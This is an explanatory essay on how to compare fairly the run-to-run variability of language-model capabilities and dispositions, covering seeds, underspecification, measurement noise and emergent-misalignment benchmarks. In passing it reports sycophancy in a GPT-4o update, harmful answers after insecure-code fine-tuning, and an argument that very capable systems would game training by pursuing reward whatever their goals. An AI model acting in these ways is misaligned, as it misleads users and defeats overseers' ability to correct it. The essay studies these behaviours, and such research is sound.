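# How to compare fairly the sensitivity of AI capabilities and dispositions to training details

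## The claim to be tested and why existing comparisons do not settle it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. Training is partly random, so a developer who trains twice in the same way on the same data gets two models that behave somewhat differently. Some AI safety researchers hold that a model's dispositions (what it tends to do) vary more between training runs than its capabilities (what it can do).

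If the claim is true, a company that has carefully tested one model's dispositions cannot assume much about those of the next model trained with the same recipe, even if the two score the same on every capability test. But most of the evidence compares unlike things.

### How training works and where chance enters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result to an author, because the model has to represent the beliefs and temperaments of many different characters to continue a story or a speech well. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes two steps (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company first fine-tunes the pretrained model on ideal responses from humans or existing models, where fine-tuning means any further training on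 a smaller dataset. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score called the reward, and the procedure shifts the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. A training run is one execution of a training procedure from start to finish, and it yields one model.

Before pretraining, the computer fills the parameters with random numbers and shuffles the text. Fine-tuning is also partly random. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where models' cognitive biases come from, names the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters as the two main sources of this randomness. RL adds another source, because the model samples its own practice responses at random. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests this sampling as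 a possible reason for the variability it found under GRPO, a common RL method. A toy example from forum discussions shows how a chance feature of the responses can become more common. Suppose the model writes ten responses, and the only two correct ones happen to use British spelling. Training then rewards the spelling along with the correctness, so the next batch contains more British spelling, and the process repeats.

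The seed is a single number that sets the computer's random number generator and so fixes most of these choices, though some variation can remain. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) set seeds for data shuffling and response sampling but allowed slight variations in the arithmetic on its graphics chips, and it warns that a new run on another system might not give identical parameters.

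### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and how often it succeeds depends on how hard the task is. For example, a model may solve nearly every school algebra exercise but few olympiad algebra problems. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, that made the model extremely sycophantic (Lambert, *An Introduction to Character Training*). Nothing suggests that the model had lost the ability to disagree.

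Many authors say "propensity" instead of "disposition." *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that capabilities alone do not explain or predict behavior, and provides scoring guides for four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Some authors use "disposition" to cover capabilities too, but the claim about training requires the narrower sense.

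### Why people expect dispositions to vary more

The usual argument starts from what training rewards. A model that reasons badly will tend to miss the right answer to a maths problem, but whether it is blunt or eager to please makes little difference to its mark. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, argues that general ability improves the score on almost any training task, even a badly designed one, so developers can produce it without designing the training precisely, but they can't produce the values they want this way.

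The essay adds that a capable model can repair its own skills. If training accidentally taught it that answers to logarithm problems begin with the digit 2, some code would eventually fail or a simulated bridge would behave oddly, and the model could trace the error. If training had instead inclined it to make users dependent on it, no such failure would expose the flaw.

This argument is about how traits carry over to new situations. Applying it to differences between training runs also requires assuming that when the reward doesn't determine a trait, small accidents of training do, so the trait varies between runs. That is plausible, but a trait the reward doesn't affect might instead stay as pretraining left it in every run.

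*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* takes this step furthest. It argues that a very capable system that knows it is in training will pursue reward whatever its goals are, because otherwise training would change it. Every goal then leads to the same reward, so training cannot select among them, and a new seed might change which one the system ends up with. The argument concerns systems far more strategic than any that researchers have measured across seeds.

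The most quoted testimony about current systems comes from roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI developer. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports roon's remark, from a video on X, that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even if the dataset stays the same. In the fuller wording circulating on forums, roon says that a new RL seed is enough to give "a slightly different personality", and that OpenAI tries to limit the drift because people come to love particular models.

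That is one half of a comparison. The quotation entered the debate through a reader's comment on the essay *Varieties of Doom*, and the commenter also reports hearing the same about other capabilities at the labs. This is hearsay, as is much of what people believe on this question. If it is correct, RL may be noisy in general, and users may just happen to notice the noise in personality.

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much a model's character can vary with the RL seed. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. The reward was a number from 0 to 9 that the model gave to its own answers, with no criteria; half of the runs used one wording of the request for a number and half used another. All 60 models came out somewhat different. The original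 always called itself Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained versions took on identities from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the reward put very little constraint on the model's behavior. The experiment is a good demonstration that chance can determine behavior that the training signal leaves open, but it doesn't show how much is left open in training a commercial assistant.

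### Path dependence

Alignment researchers debated a broader version of the question in 2022. They asked how much a finished model's behavior depends on the details of its training, and called this path dependence. If path dependence is high, a small early change can alter how the model acts in situations that training never covered, whereas if it is low, the data and the model's design determine its behavior regardless of how training proceeds.

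A model's route through training may affect what it ends up learning, for several reasons. The model might settle early on one of several workable ways of representing the world and keep it. A feature that forms early can also prevent a rival from forming, because once the first feature works, little error is left for training to correct. And some mechanisms have many parts that are useless alone, so they may form only in runs that happen to pass through the right intermediate stages. However, models sometimes switch abruptly to a better general solution late in training, which erases the effects of early accidents. Most things may also have only one sensible representation, which models can reach by many routes.

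Participants had some evidence for and against path dependence. Different seeds in RL research often gave quite different results, but induction heads, small circuits that continue a repeated pattern, had formed at around the same point in training in models of many sizes. The post that opened the discussion mostly took no position, though it included the claim in a parenthesis, saying that alignment seems likely to be more sensitive to changes in training than capabilities are. One reply proposed asking about particular training processes, saying that some are probably path-dependent and others not.

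Later work on pretraining fits that proposal. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between models that differ only in seed. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. This second convergence was faster in larger models. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. This suggests, though the study did not test it, that how much practice a model gets may matter more than whether it is practising a capability or a disposition.

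Small models can differ in capability. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine pretraining runs of a 160-million-parameter model, three with a new seed, three with a new data order and three with new starting parameters. At the lowest point of a temporary dip during training, accuracy on a task built around a repeated name averaged 27.7% and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across runs.

*Varieties of Doom* goes further than Fehlauer and colleagues and claims that models above a certain size learn similar features across training runs, tasks and even kinds of data. Critics answered that the supporting studies used small models, and that RL, in which a model learns from its own samples, need not converge the way pretraining does. Similar features also don't imply similar dispositions, since two models could represent flattery in exactly the same way and still differ in how often they flatter.

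### What a test would have to compare

Qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of how RL makes traits more or less common, according to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which appeared in December. Turning the claim into numbers takes two definitions. A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to training, such as a new seed, a different subset of the data or a small fine-tune. Now repeat the training many times, varying only the perturbation, and imagine giving each finished model an unlimited test with perfect grading. The standard deviation of those true scores across runs is the between-run spread of the behavior, written σ. The claim is that, under the same perturbation,

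σ(disposition) > σ(capability)

for typical behaviors of each sort. Nobody observes true scores, though. Every measured spread also contains measurement noise, the variation that comes from finite prompts, sampled responses and grading errors while the model stays the same.

Published figures usually cover either capabilities or dispositions, not both. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* repeated its training with three seeds for one attribute, party, and found typical standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.076 on its agreement score, depending on the model and the training method. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) also used three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, when the model reasoned before answering. These figures can't be compared directly because they come from separate studies and use different measures.

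A hypothetical example shows the problem. A team trains five assistants that differ only in the RL seed and gives each a 50-prompt personality test. In every prompt, a user states a mistaken opinion, and a judge model labels whether the assistant goes along with it. The five assistants go along in 38%, 52%, 44%, 60% and 46% of cases, a standard deviation of 8.4 points. For capabilities, the team uses another lab's results on a 14,000-question exam. That lab briefly fine-tuned one model five times, with the data in a different order each time, and the scores were 94.1%, 93.9%, 94.3%, 93.8% and 93.9%, a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The team concludes that dispositions are about forty times as sensitive to training as capabilities.

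| | Personality test | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | one trait | dozens of subjects |
| Closeness to training | no training example on the trait | much practice on similar questions |
| Perturbation | new RL seed | new data order in a short fine-tune |
| Scoring | yes-or-no verdict from a judge | answer key |
| Noise | 50 responses | 14,000 answers |
| Base rate | 48% | 94% |
| Scale | points of agreement with users | points of correct answers |

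Much of such a gap could arise just because an exam covers many subjects and the other test covers one trait. If a training run leaves a model weaker in chemistry but stronger in law, the two changes can cancel out in the exam total, whereas the trait test has no other scores to offset a change.

Closeness to training matters because the exam resembles what developers practised and rewarded, while the trait may be underspecified, meaning that models with quite different versions of it fit the training signal. If the trait is closer to training than the exam is, the gap may reverse. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. Accuracy varied more across the three than under any change of data or recipe in the study, but the rate of reasoning in Greek, which the fine-tuning had taught directly, was 100% in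 all three.

The perturbations differ too. A full round of RL with a new seed can change a model much more than reshuffling a small dataset. A worse problem is that "seed" can also mean the number that determines which responses a finished model happens to give. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied only this second kind of seed. Even when models always picked their most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. These flips are not evidence of how training details affect a model. Some don't even reflect a change in the model's behavior, since at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 came only from the judge that labeled the responses. Exams with answer keys don't have this source of error. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole response can also turn a slight change of tone into a different label.

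If each answer were an independent random draw at the average rate, noise alone would typically produce a spread of about 7 points among five identical copies of one assistant on the personality test, and about 0.2 points among five copies of the other lab's model on the exam. Nearly all of the team's fortyfold gap would therefore appear even if the runs did not differ. In real data, however, test length is not the only thing that affects the spread. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, the spread on MMLU was 0.8 points when the model answered without reasoning first, eight times the spread with reasoning on the same exam.

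A behavior's base rate, which is how often it occurs on average across runs, limits how far its score can move. An exam score of 94% can rise by at most six points, while a personality score of 48% can move far in either direction. Greek reasoning was at 100%, so it could not rise.

Even if the team fixed everything else, points on the exam and points on the personality test would not be comparable. A rise from 94% to 97% on the exam halves the errors, while a rise from 48% to 51% on the personality test hardly changes the model's disposition, yet both count as three points. The ratio also depends on the scoring scale. If the judge had rated each response from one to five, the same ten models would have produced a ratio other than forty.

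## Deciding what counts as one capability and one disposition

The team in the hypothetical comparison compared a single trait with dozens of exam subjects. To choose a better pair, it would have to know what makes a behavior a capability or a disposition, and how much behavior one score should cover. Researchers don't even agree on which label fits a given behavior. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists deception as a capability, alongside mathematical and legal reasoning, whereas safety researchers mostly worry that a model might tend to deceive.

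### Demands, incentives and trying

A wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, because it would break if hit hard enough. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities similarly, as facts about what a model would do under various conditions. A capability is a pattern of behavior that changes with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and a propensity is one that changes with incentives, such as whether a refusal would disappoint the user or whether someone seems to be monitoring the model.

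On this view, a test should produce a curve showing how the probability of the behavior changes as the demand or incentive grows. Testers have to fix the levels of demand in advance, because otherwise "difficult" just means "whatever this model gets wrong." Voudouris and colleagues compare calculating an ordinary benchmark score to dipping eight objects, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, in a cup of tea and concluding that the tea's temperature is 62.5% because five of them reacted.

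One behavior can therefore have both kinds of curve. Testers trace a capability curve by making a lie harder to tell convincingly, and a disposition curve by making it more tempting. But the definition fits some habits badly. A model that has picked up British spelling may use it regardless of incentives, so under a strict reading the habit is not a propensity, even though the model tends to spell that way. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that the division between demands and incentives may not be the only useful one.

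Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a capability roughly as something a model would reliably succeed at if it tried. Without assuming that language models have a will, they count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. They propose testing this by checking whether the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also output 57 for 24 + 34, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

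Their procedure runs many questions under several prompting methods and discards every output that was not an attempt. A model has the capability if it succeeds reliably on the remaining outputs under at least one method. Since different models respond best to different prompts, they recommend comparing models using the method that works best for each. They also argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, leaves most capabilities intact and mainly changes what a model tries to do. For example, a chatbot that declines to write hate speech is usually still able to write it.

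This definition alone makes the claim about training partly true. Suppose a new seed yields a model that skips its working on maths problems unless a user asks for it. Testers who search for the best prompt will find one that brings the working back, and the difference between the runs will disappear from the capability score. If they then measure flattery with one default prompt, any differences between the runs will remain in that score. A fair design needs to use the same prompts for capabilities and dispositions, or to report capability scores both with and without the search.

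Harding and Sharadin also discuss a counterexample to their view. If training worked so well that a model never attempted hate speech under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say it had lost the ability. One way to repair the view is to require that some action the model has a real chance of taking would lead to success. Even then, an experimenter would have no accuracy to compare for a run with no attempts.

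### Success inside an ideal band

More ability never hurts, but more caution can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* turns this difference into a formula. It starts from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, which assigns an ability θ to each test taker and a difficulty b to each question. The chance of success is

P = L(a(θ − b)), with L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

L is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the parameter a sets how steeply it rises. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

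For propensities, the paper multiplies two such curves, which is why it calls the model bilogistic:

P = A · L(a(θ − l)) · L(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the model's position on a propensity scale, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well. The first curve drops when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second drops when it has too much. The constant A = 1/L(aw)², where w is half the width of the band, makes the probability of success 1 in the middle of the band. The paper also replaces a with a + e^(1/w) − 1, which steepens the curve for narrow bands and keeps the probability of success near one half at the limits.

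When it is impossible to have too much of a trait, u goes to infinity. The second curve and A then both go to 1, which leaves L(a(θ − l)), the ordinary capability model with l as the difficulty. In this framework, a capability is a trait with no upper limit on how much of it helps.

One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff. A very cautious model takes the $10, while a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The paper places the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk. With a = 1, the formula gives a success probability of 100% at −1, 54% at either limit and 17% at 2.

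It also gives 90% at both −2 and 0, so two training runs could differ by two full levels in their attitude to risk and get the same score. Counting correct answers may therefore miss between-run spread in a disposition entirely. The remedy is to use many items with different bands and estimate θ as the value that makes the whole pattern of successes and failures most likely.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* supplies 8,376 multiple-choice items for this. It extends the approach from four propensities to 28, including altruism, narcissism and the need for power, and provides a scoring guide for each. Each item distinguishes between two neighboring levels on a seven-level scale. One option fits the stated objective, one expresses the bias, and the third is wrong for an unrelated reason. Because each item tests for an excess in only one direction, wrong answers show which way a model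 leans.

The battery is new and has gaps. One language model wrote the items, and another, which did not see the intended bands, estimated the bands from the finished items. It matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. The designers meant each item to depend on one propensity alone, but they rated it only against that propensity's guide, so they did not check whether an item for competitiveness, for example, also depends on narcissism. The paper also does not estimate where any AI system falls on the 28 scales.

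### Honesty, refusal and calibration

Honesty needs both a capability and a disposition, because a model can only lie about what it knows. Suppose models from two training runs each answer 100 factual questions under pressure to give a convenient false answer. One knows 90 of the facts and the other knows 80. Each lies about a tenth of what it knows and gets the questions it doesn't know wrong. If a judge counts every false statement as dishonest, the models get dishonesty scores of 19% and 28%, even though they are equally honest. Asking the same questions without pressure shows which facts each model knows. The experimenter can then keep the difficulty fixed and vary only the pressure.

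Refusal depends on skill as well as disposition. A model that declines a request hasn't tried to fulfil it, but it still needs some skill to judge which requests to decline. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process may be unusually cautious, or it may have misread the question. To measure willingness, the experimenter should use requests that models from every training run can easily recognize as harmful, because requests that only sound harmful also test comprehension.

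Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose two runs are equally good at sorting questions into one group they get right 95% of the time and another they get right 40% of the time. One run then declines to answer the second group, while the other guesses with full confidence. Sorting the questions is a capability and choosing whether to guess is a disposition, but a single calibration score mixes them. The nearest scale in the battery is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to pronounce on things one doesn't know. Calibration fits the idea of a band because a model can fail either by bluffing or by declining questions it could have answered. An experimenter can separate the capability from the disposition by raising the penalty for wrong answers, which changes the incentive, and separately making the doubtful questions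 harder to recognize, which changes the demand.

### How breadth makes a score look steady

Even correctly labeled behaviors are hard to compare if one score covers a much wider range of behavior than the other. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over "slices," groups of test items with similar conditions, rather than equating it with the name of a benchmark. In the following calculation, a facet is one such group, whether it tests a capability or a disposition.

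Suppose a score averages k facets. Each facet's true score has variance s² across training runs, and any two facets have correlation r, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k², because the score is an average, gives

variance of the average = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

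With 50 facets and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is s² × 5.9/50, or 0.118s². Its spread is the square root of that, 0.34s, so the average varies about a third as much as any one facet. If an exam with 50 such subjects has a between-run spread of 0.3 points, each subject has a spread of nearly 0.9 points. A single trait that also varies by 0.9 points would then look about three times as sensitive as the exam, although it is no more sensitive than the average subject.

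Once k is large, the correlation matters more than the number of facets. With r = 0.1, the spread never falls below 0.32s, no matter how many subjects the exam has, whereas with r = 0, fifty subjects would bring it down to 0.14s. When facets trade off against each other, as chemistry and law did in the earlier example, r is negative and the average varies even less.

Models with similar average accuracy can still have real differences in narrower skills. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times with different seeds to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. The 100 models had similar accuracy on reviews like those in training. The study also tested them on eight narrower skills, and the results helped predict how well each model would do on other kinds of text. Sometimes a model that was better at one skill generalized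 worse.

The formula leads to a rule for pairing. Define the effective breadth of a score as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

A score's effective breadth is the number of uncorrelated facets whose average would be as steady as that score. The 50-subject exam has an effective breadth of about 8.5. Averaging reduces the spread of facets by the same proportion for two scores only when their effective breadths are equal, so using the same number of facets on both sides is not enough if the correlations differ. The simplest solution is to compare one facet with one facet, for example multiplication of three-digit numbers with agreement with users' mistaken political opinions, and to repeat this for many pairs. The correlations between facets then don't affect the comparison. An experimenter who needs broad scores should use the training runs to estimate the correlation between facets, r, separately for capabilities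 and dispositions, and should also report the spread of single facets.

### Splitting misalignment into separate behaviors

Researchers may be tempted to use "misalignment" as a single score for a disposition. After fine-tuning only on insecure code, GPT-4o began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Studies of this effect, known as emergent misalignment, usually ask a model a few questions and report the share of its answers that a judge finds misaligned.

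Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced that number with a benchmark called EMERGE. It covers eight behaviors: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with mass-casualty weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, for 104 combinations, and tested the resulting models on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning. They expressed the change in each behavior as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable rate.

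Scores on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change quite well but often didn't show which behaviors had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a score of zero on the usual questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Researchers who measured only that score could have reported no change in disposition.

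Even sycophancy has several facets, and they changed by different amounts. Averaged over models and datasets, agreement with users' political views rose by 0.25 and going along with users on factual questions rose by 0.13, but abandoning an answer when the user asks "are you sure?" barely changed. The result can therefore depend on which facet is measured, so an experimenter should settle the list of facets before training starts.

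At the same time, the eight behaviors largely moved together. After Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average effect, one shared pattern accounted for 77.5% of the variation. If every pair of behaviors had the same correlation r, that share would equal (1 + 7r)/8, which gives r ≈ 0.74. An average of all eight behaviors would then have an effective breadth of only 1.3 and 88% of the spread of a single behavior. Adding more behaviors with the same correlation could not raise the effective breadth above 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A fair comparison would therefore match such an average with one or two exam subjects like those in the example above, rather than fifty.

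However, this correlation describes how different models responded to datasets that encouraged misbehavior. The correlation across seeds may be very different, since training toward misbehavior could change many behaviors together, while small random differences between seeds change them separately. EMERGE can't be used to check this, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with a single seed. Their error bars reflect only the choice of test items, so some of the differences between fine-tuned models could be due to chance in training.

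### When one kind of score contaminates the other

A model that doesn't try can score as less capable than it is. Suppose two runs both get 90% of chemistry questions right when they attempt them, but one run declines a tenth of the questions as too dangerous. A tester who marks refusals as wrong gives that run 81%, and the nine-point difference comes entirely from its willingness to answer. The tester can discard refusals, as Harding and Sharadin propose, but should also report the attempt rate as a separate disposition. If a run declines mostly the hard questions, discarding them inflates its accuracy, so comparing runs on questions that all of them attempted is safer.

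Refusals can also distort disposition scores. One run might decline 40 of 100 prompts and misbehave on 12 of the other 60, while a second declines 70 and misbehaves on 6 of the other 30. The misbehavior rates are then 12% and 6% of all prompts, but 20% of answered prompts in both runs. EMERGE uses both counts. It keeps refusals in the total for behaviors where refusing is the safe response, such as abusive content. It leaves them out for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, where the judge compares the answer with a reference. Both choices are sensible, but an experimenter who mixes them could mistake a change in refusal for a change in another disposition.

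Lack of ability can also hide a disposition or imitate one. EMERGE's scoring guide for dangerous content gives the top safety score to a response that engages with a harmful request but contains nothing that could enable harm. A model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to enable harm can therefore look safe. A model that forgets facts during fine-tuning will contradict the reference answers more often and may look deceptive.

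Domingues and colleagues checked how much this second problem mattered. They tested every model on science questions, arithmetic word problems and instruction following, and flagged cases where capability fell by more than five points while misalignment rose. Ministral-3-14B, the model whose behavior changed most, lost 6.7 points, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much, but its behavior changed far less. Across all combinations, changes in the four reference-based behaviors correlated only weakly with changes in capability (−0.27 at the strongest). The team also trained control models on harmless answers, in most cases to the same prompts. The reference-based behaviors rose by 0.26 on average in the misaligned models and fell by 0.02 in the controls, although average capability differed by only 1.5 points. Lost ability therefore probably explains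 little of the overall effect.

A more basic worry is that a skill may be tied to the style in which the model learned it. In an informal experiment, shared on an alignment forum as work in progress, researchers trained models on two tasks at once, each in a different style. For example, gpt-oss-120b learned to answer questions about 2024 news in plain text and to solve a table-lookup puzzle in bold. The researchers then asked for each task in the other's style and measured how much accuracy fell.

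On these simple tasks, the skills carried over almost completely between bold and plain text and between hedging and confident answers, but less between reasoning and answering directly. A model that had learned to reason before answering the news questions did increasingly badly without reasoning, even though the questions hardly required it. On chess puzzles, the hardest task, accuracy dropped substantially even when only the formatting or the tone changed. This is weak evidence, since chess answers were also longer and the model increasingly ignored the request to switch styles. Still, if seeds change how readily a model reasons aloud, they will change its exam scores too, and a tester could record one change in style as a loss of many capabilities.

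Most of the controls are easy to apply. All runs should have the same system prompt and filters, so that the test compares the models and not the software around them. Capability tests should specify whether the model reasons before answering, and the experimenter should check that it followed this instruction, then repeat a sample of the tests with the opposite instruction. Disposition tests should use tasks that every run can easily do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* built its test items this way, so that a wrong choice would reflect a bias and not a lack of skill. For honesty, this means keeping only facts that every run states correctly when nothing is at stake. Each added run shrinks the set of questions and tilts it toward well-known facts, so the experimenter should start with far more questions than the final test needs.

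## Matching how directly training shaped each behavior

Training may have covered multiplying three-digit numbers far more directly than agreeing with users' mistaken political opinions, even though both behaviors are narrow enough to compare one to one. Many comparisons have this imbalance because disposition tests often invent situations that training never covered, such as an assistant finding out that its operator plans to replace it. If behavior varies more between runs wherever training gave less guidance, dispositions will look more sensitive than capabilities even if both respond to training in the same way.

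### Underspecification

Different rules can fit the same training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first helping verb or the main clause's helping verb to the front. Both rules gave the right answer for every training question. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

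Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each dataset, varying only the seed. All of them reached 100% accuracy on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. For some mixtures of training data, however, some models scored near 100% and others near 0% on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data, just as the equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because many pairs of numbers solve it. Developers test on that same kind of data, so they can't tell these models apart, and details such as the seed determine which one they get.

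Only differences between identically trained models point to underspecification. Poor performance on unfamiliar data can also come from flaws in the training data, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the surgical ink that doctors put around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in the training images, so any run that learned those images well would rely on it too.

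### Capabilities also vary away from the training data

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the cleanest early measurement. Jordan trained 1,000 networks to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, changing only the random seed. After correcting for the finite size of the test sets, Jordan estimated a true between-run standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches, about seven and a half times as much. The estimate was about 0.18 points on two other collections that differed from the training photographs, and 0.071 on a new set of photographs meant to match the originals. All of these tests measure the same capability, labeling pictures. The networks that did best on sketches had no advantage on ObjectNet, another of the unfamiliar collections, so a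 seed that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image did not help with unfamiliar images in general.

The effect was larger in language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on new MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the same models for shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor."

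D'Amour and colleagues repeated this with a larger BERT, fine-tuning each of five pretrained copies 20 times. Accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test but varied far more on most of the tests for shortcuts. A model's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank on the test McCoy and colleagues had used (a correlation of 0.07).

Even so, training runs don't always behave differently on unfamiliar material. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in McCoy and colleagues' test. Almost all the disagreement was in the sixth, where the sentences share words but differ in meaning.

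The same pattern appears in newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter speech model with six seeds on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of read English. The share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on new LibriSpeech recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, another collection. The seed that did best on LibriSpeech did worst on Common Voice. For an 8-billion-parameter version with three seeds, the share varied by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

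Models differ more on Common Voice partly because its recordings are harder, but mostly because they are unfamiliar. To account for difficulty, Ginjala and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the average error rate on the same recordings. The result was 1.1% for easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% for hard ones and 18.6% for Common Voice.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

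Some of this variation disappears in larger models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small public models. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated list of numbers, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025), which released most of those runs, also describes training as highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers.

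However, a larger model may be able to learn a rule and still pick a different one. Zhao and colleagues repeated the unicorn experiment with 80 seeds. Three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently, while most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%. It is unclear how much of this variation remains in today's largest assistants, which are far bigger than any model in these studies.

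### The four-cell design

One experiment that measured a capability and a disposition in the same systems appears to support the claim. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents, differing only in seed, to find a yellow line in a small maze. They then put each agent in 1,000 new mazes that contained a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents still moved around competently, but many went for the line and others for the gem.

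A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels of the image, so an agent can learn to find it through either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel chose the green line, and those relying on the red channel chose the gem.

This experiment compares a trained capability with an untrained disposition. The agents had practised finding their way through mazes in every training episode but had never had to choose between two objects. That difference could explain why the disposition appeared to vary while the capability stayed the same. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the green line with a blue one, which looks less like anything the agents had learned to seek, some agents lost their competence too.

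To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs all four combinations of capability or disposition and trained or untrained. Suppose a team fine-tunes an assistant on a dataset that it wrote itself:

| | Directly trained | Not directly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | multiplying numbers written in digits | multiplying numbers written in words |
| Disposition | correcting users' mistaken political opinions | telling users that their business plan is weak |

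Multiplication in words might be harder regardless of training, and business plans might elicit more flattery than politics does. The team can control for this by writing a second dataset that swaps the columns, teaching multiplication in words and honesty about business plans, and using each dataset for half of the runs. Every behavior then appears in both columns, and averaging over the two datasets cancels the differences between the behaviors.

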